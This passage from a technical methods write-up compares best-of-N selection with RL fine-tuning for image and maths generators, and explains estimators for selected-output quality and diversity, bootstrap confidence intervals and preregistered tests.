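One side result comes closest to isolating the second term, because its best-of-16 selection uses the RL reward itself. On 258 prompts about objects that the detector knows, a single image from the original generator was correct 27.2% of the time, best-of-16 43.2% and one RL image 54.6%. Selection therefore accounts for 16.0 of the 27.4 points gained, and the step from selection to RL for 11.4. A perfect picker reached 67.0% with the same 16 candidates, so on average the candidates were good enough, but selecting by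 the reward did not always find a correct one. The split between selection and RL is approximate, since the two methods had different strengths and the automatic judging favoured the RL version.

Selection worked much better on a different task, where the reward compared the text in an image with the text the prompt requested. With this reward, best-of-N needed N = 5.6 to match a single image from a model trained on the same reward. How much RL adds beyond selection thus depends on how well the reward ranks finished outputs.

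The table shows how the choice of judge changed the gap in the main comparison, in which a vision-language model picked the best of 16 images. The first two columns give the percentage of images that each judge accepted. The remaining columns show how often the automatic judges accepted images that people had marked as correct or wrong, first for best-of-16 and then for RL.

| Judge | Best-of-16 | RL | Correct images accepted | Wrong images accepted |
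|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4 | 75.9 | – | – |
| Object detector | 59.5 | 70.4 | 78.9 / 89.7 | 13.6 / 9.4 |
| Vision-language model | 77.1 | 76.6 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 34.7 / 18.8 |

The detector's bias against best-of-16 came mostly from prompts that specified colours. The vision-language judge's bias came from how the images were selected. A similar model had scored each selected image above 15 others, so any errors in it were probably ones that such models overlook. Two other vision-language judges, one from a different family and one four times as large, made the same kind of error. A judge's accuracy on random outputs is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on selected ones.

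Bhatnagar had fixed one test in advance, which counted an image as correct only if both automatic judges accepted it. On that test, best-of-16 scored 9.3 points below RL, while people found gaps of 5.5 and 6.5 points in two separate checks. In the second check, using a picker with 38 billion parameters instead of 8 billion reduced the gap to 2.3 points, though part of that improvement may be chance. Some of RL's apparent advantage can therefore come from a weakness of the picker.

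RL made the images for a prompt more alike, including the correct ones. By one measure, 32 images from the RL version amounted to 3.1 clearly different images, compared with 4.3 for the original generator. Another RL run, without a KL penalty, was less accurate on the test prompts, and best-of-16 was at least as accurate as that run.

### Which of the RL-trained model's choices matter?

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version trained by RL on mathematics problems, with no SFT stage. RL raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3% on a set of 120 from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

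They first tested whether sharpening the base model's distribution would give the same gain as RL. They used a Markov chain to sample from the base model's probabilities raised to the fourth power, which favours answers that were already likely. On an easier test, this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL reached 84.4%. On AIME problems, it did not consistently improve accuracy. The sampler worked less well on long answers, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so the test may understate what exact sharpening could do.

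Next, they generated answers with the base model, comparing its most likely next token with the RL-trained model's at every position. Where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, they inserted the RL-trained model's token. Elsewhere they sampled from the base model. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy.

| System | Solved in one attempt | Distinct openings in 16 answers | Distinct final answers in 16 | Solved within 256 attempts |
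|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 15.6 | 9.4 | 61.6% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% | 3.2 | 8.0 | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.4% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 67.5% |

The RL-trained model lost about 80% of the variety in openings (the first 300 characters of an answer) but only 15% of the variety in final answers. Some of the loss in final-answer variety probably came from eliminating wrong answers.

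The system with borrowed tokens had three times as many distinct openings as the RL-trained model and was almost as accurate, so most of the gain didn't depend on the full loss of variety. Within 256 attempts, it also solved 6.1 percentage points more of the problems than the RL-trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0), though its lead over the base model was less certain. A random mixture of whole answers from the base and RL-trained models, chosen to have about the same single-attempt accuracy as the borrowed-token system, solved only 61.5% within 256 attempts. But borrowing tokens requires running both models at every step, so it is a way to study RL and doesn't show that an RL algorithm could keep the same variety.

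The openings did contribute to accuracy. All the answers with borrowed tokens began with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual first word. Making the base model start with that word, without any other help, recovered 35% of the gain. Bhatnagar found that early changes also carry through to the final result in image generation, where the model turns noise into an image in 40 steps. On 33 prompts where RL helped a lot, using the RL version for only the first 8 steps kept 89% of its gain.

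The same approach can be applied to mathematics. In a larger set of runs, the base model solved 20.8% of problems within four attempts, and the RL-trained model solved 19.8% with one. A selector that always picked a correct answer when one was available would therefore need about four answers from the base model to match one from the RL-trained model. A learned reward model would probably need more, since it would sometimes pick a wrong answer instead.

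## Sample budget, estimation and reading the results

Measuring the per-input diversity of best-of-16 on 500 prompts takes 128,000 generations if each of the 16 selected outputs per prompt is chosen from its own 16 candidates. Sharing a pool of 64 outputs per prompt reduces this to 32,000. The experimenter scores the whole pool with the reward model and calculates what best-of-16 would return on average over every group of 16 in it.

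The saving grows with the number of comparisons, because other scorers can reuse the pool. Testing every combination of two generators, two reward models and two test sets would take 1,024,000 generations with separate candidates for each combination, but 128,000 with shared pools. A length-only scorer or a reward model trained on shuffled labels needs no new generations. The pool also supplies the generator's own results, since best-of-1 is a single draw. Only the RL-trained model needs separate outputs. Generating 16 per prompt adds 8,000 for each test set.

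### Estimating the quality of a selected output

Sort a prompt's n outputs by reward from lowest to highest. Output i is the best of a group of N if the group contains it and takes its other N−1 members from the i−1 outputs below it. There are C(i−1,N−1) such groups, where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(n,N) groups altogether, so the probability that output i wins is

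wᵢ = C(i−1,N−1) / C(n,N)

The estimated quality of best-of-N is Σ wᵢ·qᵢ, where wᵢ is the probability that best-of-N selects output i and qᵢ is the judge's verdict on that output, not its reward. With four outputs and N = 2, the probabilities from lowest reward to highest are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. With 64 outputs and N = 16, best-of-N selects the top output 25% of the time and one of the top ten 96% of the time. To reduce the number of judgements, the experimenter can draw one output per prompt with these probabilities and judge only that one.

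The estimate is correct on average because any 16 of 64 independent draws have the same distribution as 16 fresh draws. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proves this, including for tied scores. This holds only if every output in the pool comes from the same generator with the same settings. Shah and Li (2026) point out in *Holdout Best-of-N* that four outputs from one generator and four from another are not equivalent to eight from either. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) used this kind of pool for questions about images, with 64 answers per question, a reward model to select answers and GPT-4o to score them.

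It is easy to make mistakes when coding this estimator. Bhatnagar sorts from highest to lowest and uses C(n−j,N−1) for the output at rank j, which is equivalent. Using the first formula with outputs sorted from highest to lowest would give the quality of the worst of N. The binomial coefficients also get very large (there are about 490 trillion groups of 16 in a pool of 64), so *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) cancels common factors before multiplying. Starting from wₙ = N/n and working downwards with wᵢ = wᵢ₊₁(i−N+1)/i also avoids the large numbers.

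Tied outputs should share their weights equally, since otherwise their order in the file decides which one wins. Ties can be common even when a reward model returns decimals. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) stored rewards in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and on average only 6% to 40% of the values in a pool of 960 were distinct, depending on the set-up.

### Estimating the distance between two selected outputs

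Two separate runs of best-of-N use 2N different candidates, so the pool version needs two groups with no outputs in common. Let their best outputs be i and j, with i below j. The group that i wins takes its other members from the i−1 outputs below i, which gives C(i−1,N−1) choices. All N of its members rank below j, so only j−1−N of the outputs below j are left for the other group, which gives C(j−N−1,N−1) choices. The weight of the pair is

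pᵢⱼ = C(i−1,N−1)·C(j−N−1,N−1) / T

where T is the sum of the numerators over all pairs. The expected distance is Σ pᵢⱼ·dᵢⱼ, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two outputs.

With four outputs and N = 2, it is easy to check the formula by hand. There are three ways to split the pool into two groups:

| Groups | Best outputs |
|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 2 and 4 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 3 and 4 |
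| {2, 3} and {1, 4} | 3 and 4 |

The pair (2, 4) should therefore have a weight of 1/3 and the pair (3, 4) a weight of 2/3. The numerators are C(1,1)·C(1,1) = 1 and C(2,1)·C(1,1) = 2, which give the same weights. The pair (2, 3) gets zero because C(0,1) = 0.

Multiplying wᵢ by wⱼ is simpler, but it underestimates diversity because the two groups can overlap. In a pool of 64, two groups of 16 chosen independently have the same best output about 15% of the time, and the distance is then zero. If the generator's per-input distance were 0.45 and selection left it unchanged, this method would give about 0.38, falsely indicating a loss of diversity. The pair weights in *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) are also unsuitable. They count groups that contain both i and j and have j as the best output. This is useful for assigning credit during training, but it compares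 a winner with a candidate it beat.

The pair formula works for any measure that averages over pairs, such as embedding distance. EAD needs a different method because it counts n-grams over a whole set of outputs. The experimenter can split the pool at random into four groups of 16, compute EAD on the set of four group winners, and average over many splits. EAD depends on the number of outputs, so the experimenter must also use sets of four for the other systems.

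Across-input diversity is simpler to estimate, because outputs for different prompts come from separate pools and can't overlap. Let c(x) = Σ wᵢ·eᵢ, where eᵢ is the embedding of output i for prompt x, scaled to length 1. The expected cosine similarity between the selected outputs for prompts a and b is then the dot product of c(a) and c(b). One pool per prompt is therefore enough to estimate both kinds of diversity for best-of-N.

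### How large a pool, and which N

One pool gives results for a range of N, so it takes little extra compute to plot a curve and choose the N that matches the RL-trained model's KL. The pair formula needs at least 2N outputs. With exactly 2N, the top output is in every pair, so a single odd output can distort a prompt's result. With 4N, the top output is in half of the pairs.

The ranking of two systems can change with the number of samples. Bagirov and colleagues used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model, rewarding it for the share of tests each program passed. After training, the model solved more programming-contest problems in one attempt (25.7%, up from 21.1%) but fewer within 128 attempts (51.6%, down from 54.1%). The generalisation gap can also change with the number of samples. In Kirk and colleagues' OPT runs, a larger N widened the gap for smaller models but not for larger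 ones.

### Selecting and judging with the same noisy scores

When one noisy judge both picks and scores the outputs, the overestimate can be large. Suppose 16 candidates are equally good and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest score will be about 9 points above that candidate's true quality.

Shah and Li solve this by scoring each candidate several times. With three scores per candidate, the experimenter selects a winner using the first two and evaluates it with the third, then rotates the roles and averages the three results. This gives an unbiased estimate for selection based on two scores. They prove that no method can give an unbiased estimate for selection based on all three without scoring the winner again.

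Their method assumes that a candidate's scores are independent, so it removes random errors but not a judge's consistent preferences. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so scoring a candidate repeatedly with it adds no information, and a separate judge is still necessary.

### How uncertain are the results?

The 64 outputs in a pool share a prompt, so 500 prompts give 500 independent observations, not 32,000. To get a 95% confidence interval, the experimenter draws 500 prompts from the original 500 at random with replacement, keeps each one's whole pool, and recalculates the difference between two systems. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Every system must use the same redrawn prompts in each repetition, which makes this a paired bootstrap.

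Pairing matters because a difficult prompt tends to be difficult for every system. In Bhatnagar's first human check, people gave different verdicts on the best-of-16 image and the RL image for 96 of 398 prompts, and they judged the RL image correct in 59 of those. The paired interval for the 5.5-point difference runs from 0.8 to 10.3 points in RL's favour. Treating the two sets of images as unrelated would give an interval from about −0.6 to 11.6 points, which includes zero.

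Error bars in published figures don't always show this uncertainty. Kirk and colleagues' error bars for per-input diversity scores show the standard deviation across inputs. With 500 inputs, that is about 22 times the standard error of the average.

A bootstrap over prompts treats the reward model as fixed. Kirk and colleagues found that results varied noticeably with the random seed for reward models, but not much for SFT or RLHF. A claim about reward modelling in general therefore needs several reward models trained with different seeds. As an invented example, suppose the standard error from prompts is 2.2 points and the standard deviation between reward models is 3 points. With one reward model, the combined standard error is 3.7 points, and adding prompts can't bring it below 3. With five reward models, it is at most about 2.6.

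Adding a reward model seed to the selection experiment only requires rescoring the pool. RL needs a separate training run for each reward model, so an experimenter may be able to run only two or three. The experimenter should calculate the difference between RL and selection for each reward model, then average those differences.

### One primary test

An experiment like this produces many comparisons because it involves several systems, test sets and measures of diversity. If there is no real effect in any of 20 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one reaches the usual 5% significance level is 64%. The experimenter should therefore choose one primary test before seeing any test results and label all others exploratory. A good choice is the difference in per-input embedding distance between best-of-N and the generator, since the 2023 study did not report it. The experimenter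 should also fix the judge, the number of prompts and the rule for choosing N in advance.

Bhatnagar committed such a plan to a private repository before generating any test images, and the paper lists 15 departures from or additions to it. The plan had people compare the systems on only 80 prompts, which gave a difference of 1.3 points with an interval from −6.3 to 8.8, too wide to detect the gap that later checks found. The setting it specified for stopping weak candidates early lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on the 87 prompts used to select it, but by 7.2 points on the test prompts. The number of prompts should come from a calculation, and the prompts used for tuning must stay out of the test set.

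### A worked example

All the results in this table are invented. The win rates (%) are against fixed references, and the last column is per-input embedding distance.

| | Familiar | OOD | Generalisation gap | Per-input distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (the generator) | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0.45 |
| Best-of-N | 52 | 37 | 15 | 0.40 |
| RL-trained model | 50 | 41 | 9 | 0.20 |
| **Selection − generator** | +12 | +12 | 0 | −0.05 |
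| **RL − selection** | −2 | +4 | −6 | −0.20 |
| **RL − generator** | +10 | +16 | −6 | −0.25 |

Selection with the reward model adds 12 points on both in-distribution and OOD inputs. It therefore accounts for 12 of the 16 points that RLHF gains on OOD inputs, but it doesn't change the generalisation gap. The gap narrows only in the step from selection to RL, and a third of that narrowing comes from slightly worse performance on in-distribution inputs. Selection accounts for a fifth of the lost diversity, and the step to RL accounts for the rest.

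Not all of these differences would be reliable. Suppose each test set has 500 prompts, the judge sees one output per system for each prompt, and the verdicts on two systems correlate at 0.5. The 95% interval for selection's gain is about 8 to 16 points on either test set. The interval for its effect on the gap is roughly −6 to +6, so an estimate of no change would be consistent with a substantial effect in either direction. For the step to RL, the interval for the effect on the gap is about −12 to 0, which is weak evidence that RL generalises better. With 2,000 prompts per test set, that interval would narrow to about −9 to −3. Using 2,000 prompts would take 128,000 generations per test set with shared pools, as many as the original method needs for 500 prompts.

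The table has no column for KL. If the RL-trained model is 10 nats from the generator and best-of-N is below 2, the extra 0.20 of lost diversity may come from stronger optimisation, and best-of-N with a larger N might lose as much. Even at equal KL, we would need a comparison with the tilted distribution to tell whether the objective or the optimiser caused the loss.

Length could explain the smaller loss. In the earlier model of sentence embeddings, distance is 1/(L + 1) for a text of L sentences, so making the texts about a quarter longer would lower it from 0.45 to 0.40. To reach 0.20, the texts would have to be more than three times as long as the generator's, which would be obvious from the outputs.

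The equal gains of 12 points also don't show that the reward model ranks OOD outputs as well as familiar ones, because the OOD candidates may have left more room for improvement. They don't show that annotators' preferences produced the gains either, because the table has no results for a length-only scorer or for reward models trained on shuffled labels.

### From patterns to conclusions

Real results will rarely fit one pattern exactly, and the conclusions below hold only if the intervals are narrow enough to support the pattern.

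| Pattern | Most likely conclusion | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Selection improves OOD quality, and RL adds little at equal KL | The reward model's ranking accounts for most of the gain | Length-only scorer and shuffled labels |
| Selection helps on familiar inputs but not on OOD ones | The reward model ranks OOD outputs badly, or the pool has no good ones | Perfect picker on the same pool |
| RL improves OOD quality much more than selection at equal KL | Training taught the generator something that selection can't supply | Perfect picker, then a larger N |
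| Selection and RL reduce per-input diversity equally at equal KL | The reward model's preferences are enough to cause the loss | Correlation of reward with log-probability among equally good outputs |
| Only RL reduces per-input diversity at equal KL | The objective or the optimiser causes the loss | Tilted distribution, and a copy trained on best-of-N outputs |
| Per-input diversity falls but across-input diversity doesn't | Outputs have become more specific to their inputs | Diversity among acceptable outputs only |
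| Selection increases diversity | The reward model favours unusual outputs, which may be good or bad | Judge's verdicts on the unusual outputs |
| RL has a much higher KL than selection | None about which method causes more loss | Larger N or an earlier RL checkpoint |
| A difference disappears among outputs of similar length | Length explains most of the difference | Length-only scorer, and RL with a length penalty |
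| A judge similar to the reward model reports a gain that people don't see | The judge and the reward model share errors | People's verdicts on the selected outputs, and a different kind of judge |
| Results change with the reward model's seed | The result belongs to particular reward models | More seeds, with RL repeated for each |
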